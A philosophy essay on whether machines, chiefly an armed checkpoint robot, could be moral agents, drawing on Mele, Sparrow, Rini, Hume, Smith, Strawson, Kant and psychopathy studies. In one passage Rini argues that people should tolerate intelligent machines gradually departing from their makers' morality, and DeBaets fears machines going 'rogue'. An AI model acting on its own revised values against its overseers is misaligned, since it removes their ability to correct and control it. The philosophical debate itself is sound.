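Suppose engineers spend ten years educating a checkpoint machine. Soldiers correct its mistakes, explain them and argue with it about difficult cases. The engineers then copy all its settings into a new machine, and that night the two guard neighboring roads. They notice the same things about approaching strangers and hold their fire for the same reasons. If a full moral agent must have been educated, the older machine might be one but the copy could not be, even though nobody could tell them apart by examining them.

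This is hard to believe. Perhaps only the older machine can answer for what happened during those ten years, since the copy was not there. But the copy's lack of responsibility for those past actions doesn't show that it is unable to act for moral reasons on Monday night.

Some philosophers writing about free will have devised cases that support the opposite view. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis by Gudmunsen (2023), applies several of them to machines. In one, by Alfred Mele, Ann is a philosopher who works hard and enjoys it. Her colleague Beth works less and has a more varied life. Their dean, who wants another philosopher like Ann, has scientists secretly alter Beth's values to match Ann's. Beth now works just as hard and wholeheartedly approves of doing so. Mele concludes that Ann governs herself but Beth does not. Since their minds are now similar, the difference must lie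 in how they came to be that way.

Not everyone accepts this. Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible for their actions if they identify with the motives behind them, wherever those motives came from. Gary Watson asked why it should be worse for another person to determine someone's actions than for nature to do it. Both would have to say that Beth is responsible for her new way of life, a conclusion that the philosopher Michael McKenna called "jarring".

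Beth is an imperfect model for a machine because the scientists overrode values she already had, whereas a new machine has no earlier self to override. Mele's other case is closer. Diana, who can predict everything that will happen in her universe, assembles a zygote atom by atom so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later does exactly what she wants. Ernie deliberates rationally and controls himself perfectly, but Mele thinks he is neither free nor responsible.

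Ernie presumably had parents who taught him not to hit people, but if Mele is right, this upbringing did not make him responsible. Derk Pereboom likewise thought it didn't matter whether neuroscientists program a man a few seconds or forty years before he commits a murder. These cases may show that an agent's history matters, but they don't support the idea that an agent needs an upbringing, because the problem in each is that somebody else arranged the outcome.

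The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued from such cases that even a robot with every ability a moral agent needs would not be responsible, because other agents gave it its character. Gudmunsen thinks this goes too far, because design takes away a machine's autonomy, in the philosophical sense of governing itself, only if the designers' actions are the causal source of what the machine does. A checkpoint gun that fires because its makers set a low penalty for killing farmers would clearly lack autonomy by this test. Parents also influence their children, but the children rarely turn out exactly as their parents intended.

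If Gudmunsen is right, whether a machine's actions are its own can depend on its history, but a machine might pass that test without ever having had anything like a childhood. Pritchard's question is then best understood as being about what growing up gives people. If the answer is empathy and good judgment, a machine that acquired both in some other way would qualify, though living a life might also provide something that no ability can replace.

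### Sparrow on the authority of a lived life

Robert Sparrow, who had earlier called for a ban on military robots, drew on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita to defend the importance of a lived life. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagined a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. With great effort, the doctors can probably keep Zack alive another ten years, in reduced health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack was a utilitarian philosopher but left no instructions. Adam loves him and is torn. He consults an app that can reproduce the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

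Sparrow compared Adam with two other men. Brian uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles takes his car to a garage that a friend recommended and follows the engineer's advice. Brian and Charles do nothing wrong, but Sparrow thought Adam had been shallow about something that called for deep thought. Anyone could do Brian's sum for him and the answer would be just as good, but Adam's dilemma is his own. If he later feels remorse, it will be for his own decision, however good the app's advice was.

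People do ask each other for moral advice, but Sparrow thought its value depends on who gives it. The same words may mean something to Adam if they come from a woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father, but nothing if they come from a glib acquaintance. Sparrow remarked that a thought can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could give weight to its words, and no face or body that could show whether it meant them. He concluded that a machine can advise people only as a book can.

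In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changed the story so that an AI called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide, is running out of time and has considered tossing a coin. Hal infers that Adam needs help and offers to advise him on what best fits his own values and his father's. Adam accepts, knowing that he alone will be responsible. Few people would call this Adam shallow. Gogoshin also thought that someone could rightly take a message on a tea towel to heart while knowing nothing about its author.

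Gogoshin admitted that the new story does not make Hal ethical, since Hal may have no values of its own. But the story does weaken the argument from advice. A moral subject also doesn't need the kind of authority as an adviser that Sparrow described. A nineteen-year-old soldier on her first night at the checkpoint may have no wisdom to offer about killing, but she is to blame if she shoots a stranger out of spite. Many adults who have lived narrow lives and give terrible advice are moral subjects too.

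Sparrow's second argument does bear on moral subjects. He thought a machine's decisions would never be decisions *for the machine* as Adam's are for Adam, because nobody can make sense of a machine feeling remorse. For that, he thought, guilt would have to be able to blight the machine's life and forgiveness to transform it. The young soldier may think about the stranger for the rest of her life, while the gun will guard the road again the next night, perhaps with new settings. This difference is real, and it is closer to what troubles people about machines that kill than the machine's lack of a childhood is.

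Gogoshin suggested that a machine might notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. In humans, remorse punishes bad behavior and helps to reform it, and the thought of future guilt can prevent it. A machine might not need remorse for these purposes if it reliably followed its own ethical advice. Gogoshin pointed out that most human wrongdoing comes from weakness, impulsiveness, selfishness and inattention, and saw little reason to expect these of machines. Sparrow could accept this reply and still deny that the machine had anything at stake.

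Sparrow's case that machines could never feel remorse is less convincing. He argued that people see grief in a friend's face and normally have no reason to doubt it, but that no amount of output could settle whether a machine's remorse was genuine. We could be justified in saying that a creature feels remorse only if its body and face were about as expressive as ours. This argument is about when people may attribute remorse, but a being might have feelings that nobody was in a position to recognize. Sparrow replied, following Wittgenstein, that the distinction between real and fake remorse has no application where nobody could tell them apart. He granted that a machine might one day live alongside people and express itself as they do, but suspected that it would then be unclear whether it was a machine at all. If so, his conclusion is partly about what to call a machine. He has kept to that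 conclusion, however, and *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) states flatly that machines cannot be full moral agents.

### Could people raise a moral machine?

The philosopher Regina Rini thinks someone could tell the kind of story about machines that Pritchard asked for. Her essay *Raising good robots* begins with two views of morality. On what she calls the Celestial view, which she finds in Plato and Kant, morality is the same for every rational being, so robots should follow the true morality even where humans fall short of it. Rini imagines a driverless car that drowns its two young passengers in a ditch to avoid killing three children on the road. People could not tell whether such a machine was morally better than they were or had gone badly wrong, and they would switch it off.

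Rini traces the Organic view from Aristotle through Hume. On this view, morality depends on the nature of the creature. Robots don't eat, breed or age, so human morality might not suit them. Engineers could train them to follow it anyway, but a robot able to reflect might one day ask why they had made it that way. They would have to answer truthfully that it was useful and safe for people. Rini thinks the robot would see this as oppression and would suffer.

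She concludes that people should treat intelligent machines as parents treat teenagers. The machines will begin with human norms, because their makers won't allow anything else. People should then argue with them, and put up with choices they dislike as long as the machines can give intelligible reasons. A reason is intelligible if people can at least see why someone might find it morally motivating. People should use force only to prevent obvious and immediate harm.

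This is moral education in Pritchard's sense, but Rini assumes that the robots being taught can already reflect, resent and suffer. She defends this by saying that useful robots will have to think as humans do. Yet a robot might understand why a pianist would rather die than lose her hand even if it could not suffer. If robots can suffer, the hardest part of the dispute about feeling is settled before their education starts.

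Her method also suits raising a child at home better than training an armed robot at a checkpoint. Parents can let a teenager make mistakes because most of them are small. Nearly every serious mistake by an armed robot would cause obvious and immediate harm, so its teachers would have to keep intervening. Training it at simulated checkpoints would be safer, but it couldn't hurt anyone there, and learning what it means to hurt somebody is a large part of a child's moral education.

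*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* nevertheless proposes to raise weapons in roughly this way. Engineers would add a learning system to Arkin's fixed rules and let it form habits of moral response, much as children do. Arkin objected that such a robot could not justify its choices and that its operator could not predict them. The paper replies that people are also unpredictable and that their justifications are rationalizations after the fact, so we should not demand more of robots. But parents do demand more of children, and a boy who has learned to produce a good excuse for whatever he did has not learned what they were trying to teach him.

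In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, the ethicist Amy Michelle DeBaets (2014) named four things a machine would need to become a moral agent: a body, the ability to learn, empathy, and an orientation toward the good that is more than accidental. She did not require consciousness. For her, empathy includes recognizing that others have thoughts and needs, and giving those needs weight. A robot might recognize distress from posture and tone of voice, and it should be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack before trying to help.

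DeBaets and Pritchard both put empathy near the center, but they may not mean the same thing by it. A two-year-old who cries because another child is crying feels something, while DeBaets's robot might only detect distress and act to relieve it. DeBaets knew that people would ask whether the robot's empathy was real, and thought it might be enough for the machine to reason and act on empathetic considerations. That is close to treating concern for others as a standing disposition to help them, and Pritchard's evidence about young children can't show whether such a disposition is enough.

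DeBaets also doubted that machines should be free to revise their basic goals, because they might go "rogue". Rini expects machines to move gradually away from their makers' morality and thinks people should accept it. DeBaets's caution is surely right for a weapon. But a machine that may never question what its makers wanted has a very restricted moral education, and much of what it does still comes from the people who raised it.

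### Could a moral machine evolve?

Gudmunsen would avoid this problem by letting machines evolve. Gudmunsen thinks a machine that applied a database of human moral decisions to new situations would respond to moral reasons, but could not be responsible because it would always be deferring to other people's judgment. In Gudmunsen's view, if programs varied, competed and reproduced in an artificial environment with very little interference from their makers, no other agent would be the source of what they did, because evolution is not an agent.

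According to Gudmunsen, human morality draws on biological, psychological and conceptual capacities. Bees respond to some moral reasons in a minimal sense, and chimpanzees come closer to full moral agency, but only humans have the concepts it requires. Engineers could probably evolve the biological capacities. Psychological capacities would be harder to evolve, and nobody has a reliable way to evolve moral concepts, which have appeared in only one species on Earth. Engineers might supply the concepts themselves, but this could undo the independence that evolution was meant to secure.

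Even complete success in evolving a machine would leave Pritchard's question open. Human babies are products of evolution, yet they need years of moral education before anyone holds them responsible. An evolved machine would also be an odd choice for a sentry. Gudmunsen wants its makers not to interfere, so that its actions will be its own, but an army needs to know beforehand what an armed machine guarding a road will do.

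## Why do some philosophers tie morality to sympathy?

David Hume and Adam Smith, two of the Scottish philosophers on whom Pritchard drew, gave the classic reasons for thinking that morality depends on feeling. It could depend on feeling in three ways. A being that feels nothing might be unable to judge that an action is wrong. It might be able to judge, but its judgments might not move it to act. Or it might judge and act well, but nobody could properly hold it accountable. People often confuse these claims, although one could be true and the others false, and each would rule out a different kind of machine.

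### Hume on reason and action

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He divided reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the other about causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. People use reasoning about causes to work out how to get what they want and avoid what they fear. If they cared about neither the cause nor the effect, knowing that one leads to the other would not move them.

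For example, the checkpoint machine's estimate of the chance of an attack implies nothing about whether to fire. The machine fires or waits only because of the penalties its makers set.

Hume concluded that reason is the "slave of the passions", and by passions he meant desires and aversions as well as strong emotions. A passion does not describe the world, so it cannot be true or false. It can rest on a mistake, as when someone wants a fruit that he wrongly believes to be delicious, and it disappears when he learns the truth. But if he is right about the facts and about how to get what he wants, his desire is not contrary to reason. Hume accepted that, by the same argument, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

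Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, then applied this to ethics:

1. Moral judgments influence what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people feel or do.
3. Therefore moral judgments do not come from reason alone.

Kant rejected the second premise, and other critics reject the first, at least in the strong form the argument needs. Someone who knows it is wrong to cheat on his taxes, and cheats without a qualm, seems to have made a moral judgment that does not move him. Perhaps most people act on their moral judgments only because they also want to do right. Hume's evidence, that duty often governs people, is compatible with this. Hume himself wrote that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." He meant this as an objection to his opponents, who thought that moral truths must move every rational mind, but it also describes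 the tax cheat.

One of Hume's two further arguments compares a murderer to a sapling. An acorn falls from an oak and grows into a sapling, which eventually overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a man who murders his father does to the father, yet nobody thinks the sapling is guilty. Hume concluded that guilt is not a relation that reason could discover. An obvious reply is that the murderer chose to kill. Hume answered that the choice only causes the killing and leaves the relations unchanged. This is not very convincing, because the relation between the choice and the victim might be what reason discovers. Hume himself held that outward actions have no merit and that people praise the motives behind them.

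In his other argument, Hume asks the reader to examine a willful murder from every side. He thought the reader would find motives, thoughts and a death, but no further fact called vice until he looked inward and found his own feeling of disapproval. Hume compared vice to colors and sounds, which the philosophers of his time regarded as perceptions in the mind, not qualities of objects.

### Sympathy and the impartial spectator

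In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume argued that people disapprove of harm to strangers because of sympathy, which works in two steps. Before an operation (in his day, without anesthetic), a bystander sees the surgeon lay out the instruments and heat the irons, and infers that the patient is terrified. The bystander then starts to feel something like terror too. A machine could make the same inference, but it would not come to feel the patient's terror.

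Smith gave imagination a larger role in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. We cannot sense what our brother feels on the rack, so we imagine ourselves in his place and begin to tremble. We pull back our own leg when we see a blow about to land on someone else's. Because we respond more to the other person's situation than to his visible emotion, we can even feel what he does not. Smith observed that we blush for a rude man who feels no shame, and pity a man who has lost his reason even when he is laughing and singing.

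A deaf farmer approaching the checkpoint is calm because he has not heard the order to halt. A machine built to detect emotions would correctly register his calm, but a soldier who imagined walking down that road unable to hear would be afraid for him.

Both philosophers knew that sympathy is partial. Hume wrote that we sympathize more with friends than with strangers, yet approve of the same qualities in China as in England. He explained that we correct for distance by taking up "general points of view", just as we know that a beautiful face is no less beautiful from twenty paces away. He admitted that we sometimes correct only what we say, without changing how we feel.

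Smith's correction was the impartial spectator, an imagined third person with no connection to either side. Smith imagined an earthquake swallowing up China. A humane European would say some melancholy things about it and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Still, he would be horrified at the thought of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith thought "reason, principle, conscience" held him back, rather than the "soft power of humanity".

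That is surprising in a book about sympathy, since it seems to leave the hardest cases to reason. But Smith also called the motive a stronger love, of what is honorable and noble in one's own character. According to AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, a companion to the book, he explains that we approve of our own conduct "by sympathy with the approbation of this supposed equitable judge". So his account still includes feeling, although the feeling that saves the hundred million is not pity for them. A machine that lacked only pity might therefore lack less than people suppose, but the checkpoint machine also has no character to be ashamed of.

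Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggests that an AI system could advise people whose inner spectator shares the prejudices of their society, because it could draw on a much wider range of circumstances than anyone meets in a lifetime. But Tomczak acknowledges that a system that knows nothing beyond that society may amplify the same prejudices. Tomczak also thinks that an impartial spectator must understand emotions as well as follow rules. The person who takes the advice remains responsible, in Tomczak's view.

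### Is empathy a bad guide?

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz think we should resist empathy rather than rely on it. Peterson (2017), in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others*, sets out their case before answering it. Bloom thinks that empathy leads people to care too much about one person whom they can picture and who seems like them, and to neglect much larger numbers, such as the victims of the genocide in Darfur. When Jessica, a one-year-old American, was trapped in a well in 1987, for example, strangers gave large sums to help her family. Politicians can exploit the same tendency to turn voters against outsiders. Prinz adds that empathy is not a strong motive and that anger moves people more. Both cite people with autism as evidence that people can be moral without much empathy.

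Their best experimental evidence comes from a 1995 study by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants watched an interview with a fictitious terminally ill child and could move her up the waiting list for a drug that would improve her life. They knew this would put her ahead of children who had waited longer or were in worse condition. Of the participants asked to imagine how the child felt, 73 percent moved her up, compared with a minority of the others.

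Peterson accepts that this was unfair to the other children, but he finds the rest of the evidence weaker. In an experiment by Kogut and Ritov, people gave more to one identified child than to a group of eight, but the difference was associated with the donors' own distress, not their sympathy or compassion. Xu and colleagues scanned the brains of white Americans and Chinese people while they watched a needle prick someone's cheek. Brain activity associated with empathy was weaker when the person in the video was of the other race. But the participants had no decision to make, so the study does not show that this difference affects what people do.

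Peterson's main reply is that the case against empathy makes sense only if empathy is a fixed trait, which it is not. Several studies suggest that doctors and medical students lose some of it, and in another, patients rated doctors more highly after the doctors were trained in empathy. He therefore regards empathy as a virtue, by which he means a disposition that people learn over time, that combines quick reactions with deliberate thought, and that is necessary for full moral functioning. For example, a teacher with one timid student and one arrogant one has to understand how each will take criticism. Peterson also thinks that people need empathy to learn morality. A child who sees a baseball hit a playmate in the face knows that it hurts without having to work it out. But he does not think that every moral judgment requires empathy, since some wrongs, such as tax dodging, have no obvious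 victim to feel for.

Peterson overstates his case when he makes everything depend on whether empathy is fixed, because something trainable can still be a worse guide than the alternatives. Most of the training studies he cites measured how strongly people empathized or how accurately they read faces, not how fairly they distributed their concern. One exception is a study in which reading Harry Potter novels affected children's attitudes to stigmatized groups. Bloom could also cite a study by Klimecki and colleagues, in which empathy training made people feel worse when they watched others suffer, while compassion training made them feel better. He might say we should train compassion instead. But Batson's participants rated how sympathetic and compassionate they felt, so compassion may be just as partial.

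If Bloom is right, a machine without empathy has an advantage, but only if it does not pick up favoritism in some other way. The checkpoint gun has no friends asleep in the tent, but the makers who set its penalties may, and those penalties could favor their friends.

### Strawson on resentment

Hume and Smith were mainly interested in how people approve and disapprove, while the English philosopher P. F. Strawson asked what people are doing when they hold each other responsible. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) addresses a dispute about determinism, roughly the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including what people do. Some philosophers thought blame would still be justified even if determinism were true, because it regulates behavior in useful ways. Strawson thought this defense of blame left out something vital.

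If someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help me or out of contempt, but I will resent him only in the second case. Strawson used such examples to show how much people care about the attitudes behind each other's actions. They expect some goodwill from one another, and they feel resentment when it is missing and gratitude when someone shows it. Indignation is the same kind of response on another person's behalf, and people feel guilt when they themselves fail to show the regard that others could expect.

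Two kinds of plea can soften resentment. Some, such as "He didn't realize" and "He was pushed", excuse the action, but we still expect goodwill from the person who did it. Others, such as "He's only a child", give us a reason to stop expecting goodwill, at least in the ordinary way. Strawson thought we may take an "objective attitude" toward someone we exempt like this and think about how to manage, treat or train him. An Open University course on Strawson's lecture adds that onlookers who take this attitude no longer see him as a morally responsible agent.

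A soldier who mistakes a spade for a rifle can offer an excuse, but when an autonomous gun makes the same mistake, its engineers retrain it. Retraining it reflects what Strawson calls the objective attitude. If blame were only a way of regulating behavior, retraining the gun would be a kind of blame. Strawson's account can explain why hardly anyone would call it that.

Resentment alone cannot make its target responsible, since people also get angry with printers. The resentment has to be appropriate, which seems to depend on whether the target can care, not only on how it behaves. People do resent indifference, which is an absence of feeling, but they resent an indifferent driver because he could have cared about the cyclist. A gun that cannot care is more like an avalanche, which we don't resent, unless the gun's responsiveness to reasons amounts to a kind of caring.

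### Kant's cold benefactor

Kant offers the best hope to anyone who thinks a machine without sympathy could be a moral subject. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he denied that conduct is morally good if it merely conforms to duty, as when a shopkeeper is honest out of self-interest. He also argued that the moral law can't rest on human feelings, because it has to bind every rational being, and some of them might not share those feelings. Everything in nature follows laws, Kant wrote, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of a law, which is what it means to have a will.

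In the *Groundwork*, Kant imagined a man who has always enjoyed helping people, until grief leaves him unmoved by their troubles. He drags himself out of this numbness and helps anyway, simply because it is his duty. Kant thought that only then did the man's action have genuine moral worth. He said much the same of someone who is cold by temperament but does good regardless. Many readers have concluded that, for Kant, sympathy deprives a good deed of moral worth. But he may have removed the sympathy only because, when both motives are present, nobody can tell which one the man is acting on.

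Kant does not base the duty to help on sympathy either. He argued that a world in which nobody helped anyone could exist, but that a person could not consistently will it, because that person would sometimes need the love and sympathy of others. This argument assumes a being with such needs. An autonomous weapon needs repairs and ammunition but not love, and a machine that could not suffer and wanted nothing could will a world without help without contradicting itself.

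Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) creates a further difficulty for his supporters because it lists moral feeling among the things that make a person receptive to duty at all. He meant the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure on recognizing that an action agrees or conflicts with duty. He thought nobody could have a duty to acquire this capacity, since a person without it could not have any duties, and that a human being who lacked it entirely would be morally dead. He also advised people to cultivate compassion by not avoiding sickrooms and debtors' prisons. Bachour (2014) argues that critics who accuse Kant of neglecting the emotions focus on the *Groundwork* and overlook this later work, which contains the final form of his ethics.

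The cold benefactor is not much like a machine, because the thought of his duty moves him even though other people's suffering does not. Kant may not have meant the requirement to cover every rational being, because humans have desires that pull against duty and a perfectly rational will would not. A machine with no desires would never feel tempted, but that is also true of a pocket calculator and is not enough to make something a moral subject. Kant would still ask whether the machine acted on its own conception of the law or only as its settings made it act.

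### What each claim would mean for a machine

Even if moral judgment requires feeling, a machine without feelings could still sort right actions from wrong ones, in effect by predicting what people would condemn. Someone who cannot see red could similarly sort tomatoes with an instrument that measures wavelengths. That might be enough for Wallach and Allen, who wanted acceptable behavior. But the machine would have trouble with new kinds of cases, because it would have only people's reactions to old ones to go on.

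If feeling is instead necessary for motivation, a machine might know that it was wrong to shoot the farmer and be no more inclined to spare him. Severely depressed people sometimes describe something similar, when they know they ought to phone a friend but cannot bring themselves to care. Engineers can easily give the machine goals and penalties, but whether these count as passions depends on how much of Hume one accepts. Hume allowed that some passions, such as kindness to children, can be so calm that people know them mainly by their effects. Many of his modern followers define a desire as whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and by that definition a machine can have desires. Hume himself thought that without pleasure and pain people would be largely incapable of desire or action. His argument about reason shows that an agent needs aims, but the conclusion that it needs feelings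 depends on this further claim about pleasure and pain. Even if aims are enough for action, a machine that has them might not care about the farmer in the way that morality requires, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz holds that a moral agent must be sentient.

If feelings are needed only to be answerable for one's actions, a machine without them could judge as well as the best soldier and reliably act on its judgments, but however accurate it became, it would not be a fit target for resentment or forgiveness. An army that replaced its sentries with such machines might kill fewer farmers, but when a machine did kill one, his family could hold only human beings to account.

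A machine may answer moral questions well without caring about the answers. Similarly, people with psychopathy can often say what is wrong but feel little guilt.

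## What do people with little sympathy or guilt know of right and wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, deceit, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt. Clinicians usually assess it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist. They interview the person, read his records and score him from 0 to 2 on each of 20 items. Researchers commonly use a cutoff of 25 or 30 out of 40. If people with high scores cannot tell right from wrong, that supports philosophers who think moral judgment depends on feeling. If they can tell but don't care, feeling may be necessary only to make people act on their judgments. Philosophers have raised similar questions about people with certain brain injuries and, more controversially, about autistic people.

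### Hitting a waiter and wearing pajamas

Levy (2014) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that psychologists first used the moral/conventional distinction to test children, and that even three-year-olds can tell a moral wrong, such as hitting, from a breach of convention, such as talking in class.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. Some social animals stop attacking when an opponent submits, and Blair suggested that humans have a similar mechanism that responds to signs of distress. A child with this mechanism finds it unpleasant to hit someone who then cries, and so learns that hitting is bad in itself. Nobody cries when a child comes to school in pajamas, so the child learns only that there is a rule against it. Someone without the mechanism would not learn the difference.

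The psychopathic offenders failed to make the distinction. They tended to say that everything on the list was wrong, even if the authorities allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat hitting like wearing pajamas, as fine if no rule forbade it. The psychopathic offenders were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's pain when they explained why an act was wrong.

Perhaps these men could not tell the difference and condemned everything to be safe. Or they may have known the difference and exaggerated to seem reformed, as men in a secure hospital have good reason to do when a psychologist questions them.

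Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that participants could not do well by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were moral violations and asked them to pick out which. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

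The two tasks measure slightly different things. Blair asked about one act at a time, so people had to draw the distinction themselves. Aharoni and colleagues told people there was a distinction and asked them to apply it. Someone who never otherwise thinks about victims could still do well by noticing which acts hurt somebody. The newer result suggests that psychopathic offenders can tell a moral wrong like hitting from a breach of convention like wearing pajamas about as well as other prisoners when asked to. It doesn't show whether the difference matters to them the rest of the time.

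The early evidence had other problems. Researchers had tested adults on stories written for children. Adult psychopaths called most things forbidden while juveniles with psychopathic traits called most things permissible, and it is hard to see why a lack of emotion should have opposite effects at different ages. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), describes a later study in which juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits could tell moral from conventional violations but showed many other abnormalities in their moral reasoning. Adult psychopaths show fewer, and the researchers thought this might be because moral reasoning matures with age or because adults are better at giving the answers other people want to hear.

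### Knowing without caring

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) used dilemmas instead. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital with 35 healthy men. Each man read 21 dilemmas, most of which involved harming one person to benefit others, and answered yes or no to whether he would do it. The harm was impersonal in seven of the dilemmas, as when someone diverts a train, and personal in the other 14, as when someone pushes a man off a bridge.

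All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and were less willing to harm someone for their own benefit than for other people's. The psychopathic offenders' answers did not differ significantly from those of the other men. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders, which suggested that their emotional reactions were flat. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know what is right or wrong, "but simply don't care".

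This goes well beyond the evidence. A study with 14 psychopathic offenders can detect only large differences. In four of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would help others, these men were more permissive by 20 to 40 percent, but answers varied too much within each group for this to be statistically significant. The men's average checklist score was 27, barely above the study's threshold of 26. The stress test measured how they reacted to pressure on themselves, and someone who stays calm under pressure may still feel sorry for other people. To check for lying, Cima and colleagues also asked the men questions such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend, but a liar would know to answer "very important".

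The bigger difficulty is that "Would you do it?" is a question about what someone would choose, not about what is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* suggests that people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others in their choices but not in their judgments. That finding fits the idea that they know what is right but don't care better than Cima's results do. If the Dutch offenders knew what was right and didn't care, their choices should have been worse than other people's, and they were not. The choices in all these experiments were hypothetical, so the results don't show what people would actually do.

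*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used sacrificial dilemmas, and others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as a man stealing a drug to save his dying wife. In the ranking tests, someone who appeals to the value of human life scores higher than someone who worries about going to prison, whether or not they think the man should steal the drug.

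Psychopathy correlated weakly with unusual choices in the dilemmas (0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and with less advanced reasoning (0.10). It accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in people's choices. Marshall and colleagues counted utilitarian choices as the unusual ones, but utilitarian philosophers make the same choices on principle, so even this small difference in choices is not evidence of ignorance of right and wrong.

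An average may hide larger differences between people. Marshall and colleagues cite a study of prisoners in which psychopaths with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to harm someone directly for the greater good, while anxious psychopaths were not. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) found that the checklist's four groups of traits related to people's moral decisions in contrasting ways. If callousness pushes people toward one answer and impulsiveness toward another, the total score may have almost no relation to their decisions.

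### What counts as knowing that something is wrong?

Sentimentalists can reply to all these studies that the psychopathic offenders may not have been making moral judgments at all. *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2020) describes one such view, held by the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz imagines Mary, who grows up alone without any moral feelings and then studies the great works of moral philosophy. She learns what utilitarians and Kantians say about killing, but Prinz thinks she still doesn't believe that killing is wrong unless the idea of doing it also disturbs her. On this view, a psychopath who correctly says that hitting is wrong, but has no tendency to feel anything about it, is only reporting what other people think. Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 description of psychopathy became the classic one, similarly compared psychopaths to color-blind people who can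 repeat the words for colors without knowing what they are missing.

Prinz's view protects sentimentalism from the evidence, but it also makes the theory partly a proposal about how to use the word "judgment". If correct answers count as moral judgments only when the right feelings are behind them, no survey of psychopaths' answers could prove the theory wrong.

Researchers can separate people's own standards from their knowledge of other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers said whether they personally found an action acceptable, while others said whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's knowledge of society's standards, they should have been related to the answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ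 both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. The claim that psychopaths know all the rules and lack only the motive to follow them is therefore too simple.

Their knowledge may also have more gaps than the standard dilemmas reveal. Almost everyone has heard that it is wrong to injure people, so a person can condemn it without being moved by anyone's distress. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathic traits in members of the public made little difference to their judgments about physical harm but did affect their judgments about frightening people. This is probably because there are fewer clear rules about frightening people, and someone unmoved by fear in others has little else to guide them.

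Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found that 20 psychopathic offenders judged accidental harms to be more permissible than 25 others did. Most people excuse a genuine accident despite being upset about what happened to the victim. Psychopaths may have less distress to overcome. Suppose a sentry at the checkpoint mistakes a spade for a rifle and kills a farmer. His comrades may agree that he was not to blame and still be troubled by the death for weeks. A psychopathic comrade would also say, correctly, that the sentry was not to blame, but might not see that there was anything else to think about.

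Levy thinks this affects how much we should blame psychopaths. Even if a psychopath knows that morality forbids harming people, he may not appreciate what it means to be harmed. In that case, Levy thinks his wrongdoing is less serious than the same act by someone who does. American courts generally hold psychopaths criminally responsible. This seems reasonable for a swindler who hides his fraud, because he clearly knows that he is cheating people and that they would object. But he may know this without understanding why they would object, and Levy's argument applies more strongly to anything that has learned the rules without ever having been hurt.

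### How little do psychopaths feel?

These studies are relevant to machines only if psychopaths lack moral feeling. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* (Palo Alto University, 2025) describes a review by Larsen and three colleagues of 66 studies of empathy in 5,711 people assessed with the Hare psychopathy checklist. Of the 1,672 statistical results in those studies, 89 percent showed no significant relation between psychopathy and empathy. The reviewers found little evidence that people who score high on the checklist differ from others in their capacity for empathy.

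The review doesn't establish that psychopaths have ordinary sympathy. Many of the studies used questionnaires, on which a callous person can easily claim to care. Others asked people to identify emotions from pictures of faces, which a good con artist might do very well. More than a third of the studies reported their statistics incompletely, so the reviewers could not calculate an average effect. And if psychopathy made no difference, about 5 percent of the results would have been significant by chance, so 11 percent is slight evidence of a difference. Still, after this review it is hard to claim that psychopaths are known to have no empathy.

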